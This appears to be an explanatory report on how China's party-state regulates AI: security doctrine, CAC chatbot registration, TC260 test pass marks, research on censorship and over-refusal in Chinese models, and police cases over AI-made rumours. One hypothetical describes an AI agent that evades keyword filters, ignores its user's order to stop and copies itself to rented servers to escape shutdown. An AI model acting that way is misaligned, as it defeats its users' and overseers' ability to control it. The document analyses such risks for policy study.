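# Chinese state concern that advanced AI could escape control and disturb social order

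## The institutions, and what control and social order mean to them

The Chinese Communist Party and the state it directs treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as both a source of growth and a security problem. They worry that people may use AI to spread material or organise in ways the authorities cannot manage, and that AI systems may themselves start to act in ways that neither their developers nor the authorities can stop. The first concern grew out of a much older worry about what people do with information, which led to most of the binding rules. The second is recent. Chinese regulators first set out an explicit scenario of AI escaping control in September 2024, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters overview in The Straits Times. The same few Party and state bodies deal with both concerns.

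### Who does what, and for whom

The Communist Party directs China's government, which consists of the State Council and its ministries. The Central Committee, with about 200 full members, is formally the Party's highest body between its five-yearly congresses. But the much smaller Politburo, led by General Secretary Xi Jinping, makes most decisions in the Committee's name and assigns particular policy areas to commissions of senior officials.

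The Central National Security Commission coordinates security policy. Xi told its first meeting, in April 2014, that he wanted a security system that was "centralized, integrated, highly efficient, and authoritative"; the speech appears in his *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025). The commission is a Party body with no government counterpart, and outsiders see very little of what it does.

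AI companies deal directly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which leads on rules for AI services open to the public. Jamie Horsley's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (DigiChina, 2022) traces it to an office that the State Council set up in 2011 to clean up online content. Since 2018 the Party has listed it under the Central Committee as one institution with two names. It issues rules and fines under its state name, and its Party name is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Its director in 2022 was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Xi chaired the commission from 2014, but by March 2024 Cai Qi, the Party's fifth-ranked official, had replaced him, according to Trivium China's *Cai Qi rules China's cyberspace* (2024). The chain of command behind a chatbot rule therefore runs to the Party's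 top leadership without passing through the cabinet.

Two ministries do the policing. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. The Ministry of Public Security runs the ordinary police, including those who pursue people over what they post online. Both belong to the State Council and take political direction from the Party. Neither leads on AI regulation, but a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security is listed among the drafters of the national safety standard for generative AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

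The economic bodies have other priorities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industries from telecoms to cars. One of its research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, evaluates AI models. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that Chinese evaluators look for answers that harm the country's image as well as advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), drafts the five-year plans. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts these among the country's most authoritative policy documents because they shape budgets and officials' incentives. The NDRC's high-tech department also wrote an explainer for "AI+", the State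 Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy. *Reflections on 石英, “智能社会”研究三题* (2025) discusses this explainer among other texts.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns general demands into requirements that engineers can test. It sits under the CAC, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, and its drafting groups include both officials and the firms they regulate. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud all worked on the generative AI standard.

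Lee (2022), in *Cyberspace Governance in China*, calls the whole arrangement a "noodle bowl", and the institutions' roles do overlap. After a broken brake pedal bracket on a Maextro V800 car became a public controversy, MIIT, the car regulator, announced an investigation. The research group China Media Project found it more interesting that the CAC, an internet regulator, would take part.

### Why political security comes first

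These bodies work under the doctrine of "holistic national security" (总体国家安全观), which Xi set out in that 2014 speech. He listed eleven fields of security, including culture, society, information, and science and technology, so a chatbot can be a national security matter even if no one uses it as a weapon. He gave some kinds of security priority, calling the people's security the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task", and economic security the foundation. Political security means the security of Party leadership and the socialist system.

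A year later the legislature wrote this order into the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015, English text in China Daily). Article 3 repeats Xi's formula almost word for word, and Article 4 puts all security work under Party leadership. Article 2 defines national security by listing the regime first, ahead of sovereignty, territory and the welfare of the people. Article 23 requires the state to "maintain its ideological domination", a duty that plainly extends to AI systems that answer millions of questions about history and politics.

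The official reasoning for this order is that the Party protects everything else. Xi said in 2017 that upholding the Party's leadership is fundamental to national security, and by this reasoning whatever weakens the Party also endangers the people. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm*, Party leaders have for decades described China as the target of hostile schemes to upset its stability and end Party rule. Xi's predecessors regularly warned about dissent, protest, online media and corruption, and Xi built these warnings into a system. That system is hard to argue with from inside because it doesn't allow for cases where the Party's safety and the public's conflict.

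When the law passed, the legislator Zheng Shuna described its domestic purpose as "political security and social stability", according to *Chinese law broadens national security to include internet, space, domestic 'threats'*. Social stability is the Party's term for the absence of unrest, mass protest and organised challenge to its rule. Something can threaten stability in this sense without being false or violent, as an accurate report of layoffs might.

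The Chinese word for security in all these phrases is 安全 (ānquán), which is also the word for the safety of a car. English speakers usually distinguish safety, the prevention of accidents, from security, the prevention of deliberate harm, but Chinese speakers can use 安全 without specifying which they mean. CSET's translators had to choose between the two when translating the title of the generative AI standard. The Chinese drafters' own English version has "security requirements", but CSET chose "safety" because the drafters mostly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems.

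Outside observers disagree about what officials now mean by the word. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment researcher, told China Media Project that in AI policy it used to refer mostly to ideological security, political stability and content control, but that official texts had begun to use it for catastrophic risks as well, much as Western researchers do. Alex Colville is unconvinced, noting in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the same generative AI standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity and social stability.

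Colville and Sheehan largely draw on different documents. Colville uses a standard that regulators apply to products, while Sheehan uses a Party decision and the explainers around it. Sheehan, writing with Singer, agrees that control of politically sensitive content has driven the binding rules so far. The most likely reading is that the word has broadened in meaning while political security is still the top priority.

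### Two ways of losing control

"Control" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the state's control over information and people, or human control over machines. Chinese writers on AI usually use 失控 (shīkòng, "loss of control") to mean humans losing control of a machine.

A hypothetical case shows how one system could both escape control and disturb social order. A delivery company gives its couriers an AI agent, a system that plans tasks and carries them out with software tools and little step-by-step instruction. When the company cuts the rate per parcel, one courier tells the agent to get the old rate back. The agent works out who else has lost money, writes to 30,000 couriers, words each message differently so that keyword filters miss it, and proposes that everyone log off at eight on Monday morning. So far the agent is doing what its user wants, and the company could still switch it off.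 Only the authorities have lost control, because they face a mass stoppage that censors did not foresee and that has no organiser of the usual kind for them to summon.

On Sunday the courier gets nervous and tells the agent to stop, but it carries on. It has copied itself to rented servers, where the company can't shut it down, and it is still recruiting. The user, the developer and the state have now all lost control of it.

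The two problems need different remedies. Content filters and real-name accounts might have dealt with the stoppage, but they would do nothing about an agent that ignores its user. The company needs a working off switch for that, and limits on where the software can copy itself. A complete log of the agent's actions would help with either problem, which is one reason it can be hard to tell from a rule's text which worry led to it.

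Sheehan and Singer write of the Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A system that no human controls is also outside the Party's control, but a system can be entirely under human control and still be outside the Party's. For example, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so someone running one on a private computer may have full command of it while the state has none. The phrase "loss of control" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies who has lost it.

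### What each kind of document can prove

Chinese documents about AI rank differently by legal force than by political weight. The legal ranking is easier to determine because the legislature set it out in the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), also in English from China Daily. The constitution comes first, followed by laws, the State Council's administrative regulations, and the rules of individual ministries.

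A law normally goes through three reviews over six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the national legislature, so a law is good evidence of a settled commitment. It is weaker evidence of what will happen to any particular company, because its wording can be as broad as that of the National Security Law.

Ministry rules are narrower, because under Article 91 of the Legislation Law a ministry may only implement what a law or a State Council decision already provides for. Without such a basis, it may not add to citizens' duties or to its own powers. A rule therefore shows what a regulator intends to do now, and a joint rule shows that several ministries could agree. Neither proves that the Politburo cares much about the subject. Horsley noticed that lawmakers have written "CAC provisions" where they would normally write "departmental rules", so the exact legal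 rank of those provisions is unclear.

National standards with the prefix GB/T are formally recommendations, but they gain force when a regulator uses them as its test. TC260's drafters wrote the generative AI standard partly to support registration (备案), a filing that providers of public chatbots must complete with the CAC and which in practice works as approval before release. A standard shows what officials and companies think they can measure, but CSET's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of this one while Chinese firms compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

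The important framework here is TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer treat it as a guide to what China's AI policy experts think and which standards may come next. They have some grounds for this, as TC260 published a draft plan for the standards only four months after the Framework's first version. The Framework is much less useful as a guide to priorities, because a risk that seriously worries the leadership can appear in it alongside one that a single professor pressed for, with nothing to distinguish them.

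Xi's speeches have no legal force either, but officials cannot ignore them. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, explains that leaders argue in internal channels and then publish the outcome as a fixed phrase, a *tifa* (提法), which officials repeat verbatim to show loyalty. Xi's statement in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" may turn out to be such a phrase. If so, fifty ministries repeating it would still be evidence of only one decision. Wang also warns against counting how often a word appears in a single speech. Specific detail is more informative. *AI Safety in China #20* highlighted the official summary of a 2025 Politburo study session because it mentioned monitoring, early warning and emergency response, where earlier high-level texts had been vague.

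Articles that officials sign rank further down the political order. State Security Minister Chen Yixin's September 2026 article is good evidence of what his ministry wants others to worry about. It could also be a bid for a bigger role, and it does not commit any other ministry.

Essays in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, are probably the easiest to overrate. The issue reviewed in Manoj's *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition*, for example, contains a speech by Xi, a piece by the editorial department and essays by scholars. Only the speech is the leader's word. Yu (2026) wrote the *Qiushi* essay *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* as head of the MIIT academy that evaluates models, which gives it some standing, though less than a Party decision would have. Publication proves that the editors found an argument acceptable, but not that anyone has adopted it.

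Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, sorted Chinese media sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turned her scheme into a chart. Even careful sorting has limits. ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics* says close reading can catch a shift in policy, but warns that most such readings rely on assumptions where facts are missing.

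### Four questions for each case

Readers can judge the significance of a rule, incident or text by asking what disorder officials fear, who would lose control (the developer, the user or the state), what rule or action followed, and what evidence there is that anyone enforces it.

Good answers to all four questions are rare. In July 2021 the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after the company had raised $4.4 billion in New York. It barred new users, ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps, and a year later fined the company $1.2 billion. The enforcement was clear, but the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, and Horsley could only suggest that politics may have mattered more than data security. The Framework, by contrast, describes machines escaping human control in some detail, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring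 it.

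## The 2023 chatbot rules: registration and testing before release

In the summer of 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent withdrew two chatbots from QQ, a messaging app with more than 800 million users, according to Liu's *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*. Turing Robot's BabyQ had answered no when users asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Oppenheim's *Chinese chatbots deleted after criticising the ruling Communist Party* (2017) reports that when someone typed "Long live the Communist Party", BabyQ asked whether such corrupt and incapable politics could last. Microsoft's XiaoBing had told users that its "China dream is to go to America", according to Darrow's *Uh Oh* (2017). Tencent's statement, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*, did not mention politics, and said only that independent companies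 provided the bots and that Tencent was "adjusting the services".

No crowd gathered because of these answers, and Tencent could switch the bots off, so neither it nor the developers had lost control in that sense. The authorities' difficulty was that no person had written the offending sentences. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a system of delegated censorship, in which companies watch what their users post, and the CAC watches the companies and can fine them or shut them down. This works for a post, which has an author and which a moderator can delete for everyone at once. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, who has already read it by the time a screenshot reaches a moderator. The obvious remedy was to check chatbots before release, and regulators developed a procedure for this over the next six years.

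### From chat rooms to chatbots

The legal test for who must go through the procedure dates from November 2018, when the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued a rule for online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (具有舆论属性或社会动员能力). The rule is available in English from Sabio as *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*. Its list of services includes forums, blogs, chat rooms, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and mini-apps, according to *CAC Releases Regulation on Security Assessment of Internet Information Services* (2018), a summary by USITO, a trade body for American technology companies. A catch-all clause adds any other service that lets the public express opinions or could be used to rouse people to a particular action.

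So the test is what people could do with a service, regardless of what they have done with it so far. A cooking forum probably meets the test once readers can comment. This fits the fear behind the rule, that a crowd could form somewhere the authorities are not yet watching.

The rule required companies to inspect themselves more, as the foreword to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) points out. It did not ban any new kind of speech. LexisNexis (2018) counted five circumstances in which a company must assess its own security and answer for the result, including when it launches a new service or function of this kind and when it adopts new technology that substantially changes an existing service. China Media Project's interpretation of this wording, which has held up well, was that the government did not want new technology to catch it unprepared.

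The CAC and three other bodies used the same phrase in rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. These algorithms decide which videos or articles each user sees, and can show one video to millions of people in an afternoon. Companies whose algorithms fit the phrase had to file basic details and a self-assessment with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service. The filings gave the CAC a list of which companies were running which algorithms.

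When ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into generative AI in late 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already had a legal test, a form of self-assessment and a filing system. Article 17 of its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) combines them by requiring anyone who offers a generative AI service with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 algorithm rules. The measures set no threshold, such as a number of users, below which a public chatbot would clearly fall outside the test.

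### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 13 July, to take effect on 15 August. The official Chinese text lists six other bodies as joint issuers of the final version: the planning agency NDRC, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries for education, science, industry and public security. Several of these exist to promote the industries that the draft would have burdened, which may partly explain why the final text was milder.

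The largest change was to the scope. The draft covered companies that developed or used generative AI products to serve the Chinese public. Article 2 of the final text covers providing services to the public in mainland China, and it exempts companies, universities, research institutes and cultural bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A bank can give its staff an internal chatbot, and a laboratory can train a model for its own experiments, without registering either. Three lawyers at the firm Han Kun thought this greatly lightened the burden on companies during development (Duan, Cai and Jin, *平衡与发展*, 2023). The state can apply separate rules to news publishing, film-making and literature, so a film studio using AI isn't necessarily any freer.

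The drafters also gave up some demands that no developer could have met. Cai Peng (2023), of the law firm Zhong Lun, lists the changes in a side-by-side table. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. Language models produce plausible text that is sometimes false, so every provider would have been in breach from the first day. The final text requires effective measures to improve accuracy. The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a forbidden answer, and the final text keeps the retraining but drops the deadline. It also drops a clause requiring users to give their real identities, although other Chinese laws already require real names for many online services.

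The final rules narrowed the registration requirement. The draft required every company to complete the assessment and filing before it offered a generative AI product to the public. The final Article 17 applies only to services that meet the mobilisation test, and it no longer includes the word "before". Removing that word made little difference in practice. CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, describes registration as mandatory before public launch, and regulators apply it that way.

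PwC's August 2023 briefing noted that the drafters had removed fines and the power to end a service permanently. The draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan would have been trivial for a company that trains large models. Suspension matters more to such a company, and officials can still suspend a service where no other law sets a penalty, if its provider refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious. Providers can still be fined under the cybersecurity and data laws. Inspectors can demand an explanation of a model's training data and algorithms, and the CAC can have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules.

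The consultation left the political requirements largely unchanged. Article 4 still requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The industry mainly gained room to develop models, along with some tolerance for honest mistakes.

### One model on its way to the public

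The generative AI standard GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET translated, has been in force since November 2025. A company following it to develop a chatbot takes a random sample from each website, data supplier or open dataset before collecting training data there. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company must not collect anything from that source. For example, if it samples 1,000 posts from a discussion forum and finds 60 bad ones, or 6 percent, it can't use any of the forum's posts, including the harmless ones.

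The developer samples each source again after collecting the data, then filters everything with keywords, classification software and human spot checks. If it uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, but nobody has said what proportion is reasonable. The people who label data for safety training must take lessons and an exam, and a reviewer must approve every item they label.

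The next step is to test the model's answers against the pass marks set out below. The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document (TC260-003) from which the national standard developed, requires the report to mark each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If the company did the assessment in-house, at least three responsible people sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of its legality. One person can sign in two of these capacities. Named people are now responsible for a registered chatbot, whereas in 2017 Tencent could point to an outside supplier.

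The company submits its documents to the CAC's local office, in this case Zhejiang province's. Officials there review the documents and test the model, then send the application to the national CAC, which makes the decision. Some of these checks are evidently thorough. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account in which specialised CAC teams audited models with "a strong focus" on how they answered politically sensitive queries.

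A successful applicant gets a registration number, which it must display in its product along with the model's name. A developer who builds an app on someone else's registered model needs only an entry with the local office (登记).

After release, the company must watch for malicious input, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, handle complaints, and repeat its safety assessment after important updates. It must also suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets the company choose the number, as long as it tells users the rule.

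The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a phone. These must carry their own keyword library and keep safety logs, which the system can upload when the phone is online or export locally. The keyword library lets the phone do filtering that a company could do on its own servers for a remote chatbot. Someone who privately runs an open-weight model has no provider between them and the software.

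By 31 October 2026 companies had registered 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had recorded another 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Two months earlier the figures were 1,112 and 731, as Yicai reported in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registration is speeding up. Companies registered 446 services in all of 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). They registered another 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

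These figures are good evidence that companies take the duty seriously, but they reveal little about how strict the examiners are, because the notices leave out services that failed or gave up. The CAC's campaign against AI misuse between April and July 2025 is better evidence of strictness. The public report on the campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, named companies and what they had changed: Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, while 360 and DeepInsight improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

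### The pass marks

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as the yardstick for the security assessment in Article 17. The national standard of 2025 keeps its numbers. Both documents divide the dangers into 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "core socialist values". They include subversion, harm to the national image, separatism and threats to social stability, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.
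- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

The company writes three banks of questions, which it must update at least monthly. The main bank needs 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. Those minimums total 1,130, so the company has some freedom in choosing the remaining 870. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspect keywords, which it updates weekly.

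| Check | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | at least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | at least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | at most 5% |
| Clean training data, checked by hand | none | 4,000 items | at least 96% |
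| Clean training data, checked by software | none | 10% of all data | at least 98% |

The limit on needless refusals, the least expected of these rules, prevents a company from making its chatbot safe by having it refuse every question about politics. The test questions that a chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as harmless subjects such as geography and customs. The drafters evidently want chatbots to discuss China, but in an acceptable way.

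In a hypothetical test, the Hangzhou company's chatbot gives clean answers to 930 of 1,000 questions from the main bank, and passes with 93 percent. It also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 97 percent, where 285 would have been enough. But it fails on the 300 questions it should answer, because it refuses 24 of them, or 8 percent, and the limit is 15. It has learned to avoid anything that sounds political, so it won't explain how the national legislature works.

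When the engineers loosen the filter, needless refusals fall to 12, or 4 percent, which is within the limit. But the model now refuses only 282 of the forbidden questions, or 94 percent, and fails a check it had passed before. Adjusting one filter may never satisfy both limits, so the model has to get better at distinguishing a question about the legislature from a request for a leaflet against it.

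The consequences of failing are not entirely clear. Under TC260-003, a company that fails one provision is found to have "partially met" the requirements overall, and it must explain the failure and any plan to fix it. The 2025 document puts the 90 percent requirement in its main text and the two refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". Officials therefore have some room to be lenient or strict.

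The samples are also small. A model that refuses 94 percent of forbidden questions overall would have slightly better than a one in four chance of passing a single test of 300. And the company writes the questions and grades the answers itself. The questions officials ask the model during their review are therefore probably a harder test than the published percentages.

### What the models refuse

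Independent researchers have tested Chinese models without relying on the companies' question banks. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five foreign ones, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations where possible. They drew the questions from events censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The foreign models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

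The Chinese models also gave false or incomplete answers. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses missed the essential facts completely, against 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models in that comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Users can tell from a refusal that they have hit a limit, but someone who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt the false description.

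These percentages come from questions that Pan and Xu chose largely because they are sensitive, so they don't show how the models behave in ordinary conversation. The models are also old, dating from 2023 and early 2025. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten newer models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi from China and recent American models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 216 political requests, all lawful and non-violent. The requests varied in whether they supported or opposed the government, whether they expressed an opinion or organised people, and whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Versions of a request for different places differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

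When asked in English, the four main Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China and 24 percent of the same requests about a foreign country. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government. They refused 33 percent of requests that only expressed a view and 60 percent of those that would bring people together. Even among pro-government requests, refusals rose from 24 percent for opinions to 54 percent for mobilisation. For similar requests with no political content, the difference was only 8 percentage points. This pattern closely matches the 2018 legal test, under which the capacity to mobilise people matters regardless of the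 cause.

In Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same size, but the models more often evaded the request without openly refusing. Evasions made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, calls outright refusal "hard" censorship and evasion "soft" censorship. Researchers who count only refusals will miss much of the soft censorship.

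However, not every refusal is political. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that some apparent refusals were replies that the model had no information about the person.

### Regulation, training data or caution

The Interim Measures may not be the only cause of all this. Chinese models learn from a Chinese internet that censors have been removing material from for decades, and they can't repeat material missing from their training data. There is decent evidence that this matters. GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which no Chinese regulator supervises, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to a study that Osmonbekov (2026) covered in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

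Pan and Xu, however, found that the developer's nationality mattered more than the language of the question, which is the reverse of what we would expect if training data were the main cause. Each model refused somewhat more in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if Chinese models are just worse at the subject or built for different customers. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the difference between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. If censored Chinese text were the whole explanation, the difference should have been larger in Chinese. The greater number of evasions in Chinese hides some of the difference, but not all of it.

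DeepSeek-R1's restrictions may well come from both its training and the company's own service. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 diverged clearly from a mostly Western group of models, but a version of it on Amazon's cloud did not. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about American politics. This suggests that the company added something to its own service. *Bilingual Bias*, however, cites earlier work in which R1's evasions carried over to other models trained on its output, which suggests that they come from training. Both explanations would fit the national standard, which requires companies to clean the training data, tune the model and filter the conversation.

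Companies may also make their models refuse more than anyone has told them to. The Chinese models in the study by Liu and colleagues refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, though they could usually distinguish such criticism from mobilisation. When the researchers asked them to classify similar requests, three of the four models correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time, while Doubao sometimes refused to classify. American models also refused more requests about China, rejecting 23 percent of them and none about the foreign democracies. Chinese law can hardly be the direct reason for that difference.

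General caution about harmful requests is a weaker explanation. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether 19 models will help with influence campaigns, includes 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China. Ten of the models treated these much like other political material, and their compliance dropped by less than 10 points. Claude Opus 5 helped more often with the critical claims than with harmless ones. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the two Chinese laboratories' low scores to political censorship, so some of what looks like good safety behaviour in their models is political filtering.

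Regulation itself gives companies a reason to be cautious. A company that allows a forbidden answer risks suspension, while one that refuses a legitimate question mostly risks annoying a user. The 5 percent ceiling should discourage needless refusals, but it applies only to questions the company has put in its own bank. Most plausibly, regulation pushes companies toward refusing, nervous companies refuse more than they need to, and the training data have a smaller effect of their own.

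That is still an inference. ChatGLM, the only one of Pan and Xu's Chinese models from before August 2023, refused far less than the others, but it came from a university, which might explain the difference equally well. Liu and colleagues also compared Chinese and American models across political and non-political harms, but the result was statistically weak and disappeared when they excluded two permissive American models. A study of the same model before and after its registration would provide stronger evidence than any of this.

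### Censorship or safety?

Many readers will feel that these rules have little to do with AI safety, and CSET's editors have some sympathy with that view. In their introduction to a related draft standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, they note that its idea of safety includes preventing physical harm and disinformation but also censoring criticism of Party rule.

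The regulators would reject the distinction. Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists national security and the public interest alongside the rights of citizens, and under the Party's doctrine an attack on its leadership endangers everyone. They could fairly point out that 23 of the 31 risks fall outside the "core socialist values" group, and that most people would want a chatbot to protect privacy and avoid dangerous medical errors. But the testing rules give that group more weight than its share of the list. It accounts for 400 of the 1,130 questions that the minimums require, and the bank of questions a model should refuse has to cover only that group and discrimination.

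None of the 31 risks on the list is about a model that helps build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. TC260-003 did tell companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to attend to the risk that people would use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test question or pass mark to any of this. The 2025 standard drops the paragraph altogether, so a company can now satisfy the whole standard without checking whether its model can copy itself. The drafters may have thought the paragraph belonged in TC260's broader framework on AI risks, which appeared between the two documents.

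The best case for taking this regulatory system seriously anyway is Sheehan's 2023 argument that tools such as the algorithm registry are reusable, and that officials gain skills and structures from each rule that make the next one easier to write. The CAC now knows who offers which model, can demand evidence before release, and has staff who are used to testing models. Changing what they test for would be much easier than starting from nothing, and the tests for dangerous chemistry that Singer, Elmgren and Guest found are a first step in that direction.

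This argument is convincing for dangers that show up in an answer. A bank of 500 questions about nerve agents would work much like one about separatism, and the 95 percent threshold could be raised. The argument is less convincing for a model that behaves well under questioning but badly when given tools and a long task. Testers would have to watch such a model for hours or days, which takes different skills from judging its replies.

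Registration could also come too late. It starts when a company wants to offer a service to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures exempt development and internal use, the concession that mattered most to the industry in 2023. If a model copied itself out of a laboratory during training, its developer and the state could both lose control of it before the developer had to register.

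## AI-made rumours: labelling rules and police cases

Registration tests what a chatbot will answer, but it does little about what people do with the answers. Someone can ask a registered model for a short story about a bridge collapse and post the result as news, or use a foreign chatbot that was never registered. To deal with this, regulators make companies label synthetic content under rules from 2023 and 2025. Police also use public-order law to punish people who spread false reports, whether or not a machine wrote them.

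### Why a fake flood is a police matter

Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026) lists ten AI rumour cases that the Ministry of Public Security publicised that November. One person made a fake video of crowds fleeing as the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, a tourist attraction, snapped, and added that people were safer at home. Another person depicted a Guangzhou night market under water almost up to the power lines, though there had been no flood. A third posted fake pictures of themselves in police uniform in front of police vehicles. Others invented a norovirus outbreak that closed schools in four provinces, and an exam candidate whose answer papers someone had swapped.

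The ministry's usual complaint is that a post caused panic and disturbed public order. One person at home can now make a convincing video of a collapsing bridge, which used to take an effects studio, and officials have to check the bridge before they can deny the story. In *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (2026), Jiang quotes the internet regulator in Shanxi province, which blamed the "high realism, fast dissemination and strong misleading effects" of such material. The software in these cases does what its user asks, so no AI system has escaped control, but the state loses control of what people believe for a few hours, and they may act on those beliefs.

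In Qinghai province, a man used AI to generate a picture of himself in the Yellow River, apparently attempting suicide, to frighten his wife. Police launched a full emergency search and later detained him, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026).

Most of the people the police catch are trying to make a little money, and the ministry's list includes little about politics. By the police's account, nine of the ten cases were about gaining followers or sales, and in the tenth a disgruntled fan faked a performer's post. Officials also fear that foreign governments will use the same tools for "cognitive warfare".

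The makers of the bridge video, the flood video and the police pictures face "criminal coercive measures", which restrict a suspect's freedom during an investigation. The other seven cases ended in administrative penalties, which police can impose without a court. The ministry printed the relevant law under its list. Under Article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, deliberately spreading rumours or false reports of disasters carries five to ten days' detention and possibly a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $150), with lighter penalties for minor cases. Under the Criminal Law, an invented disaster report that seriously disrupts social order can bring up to three years in prison, or three to seven years if the consequences are serious.

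### Three rumours and their authors

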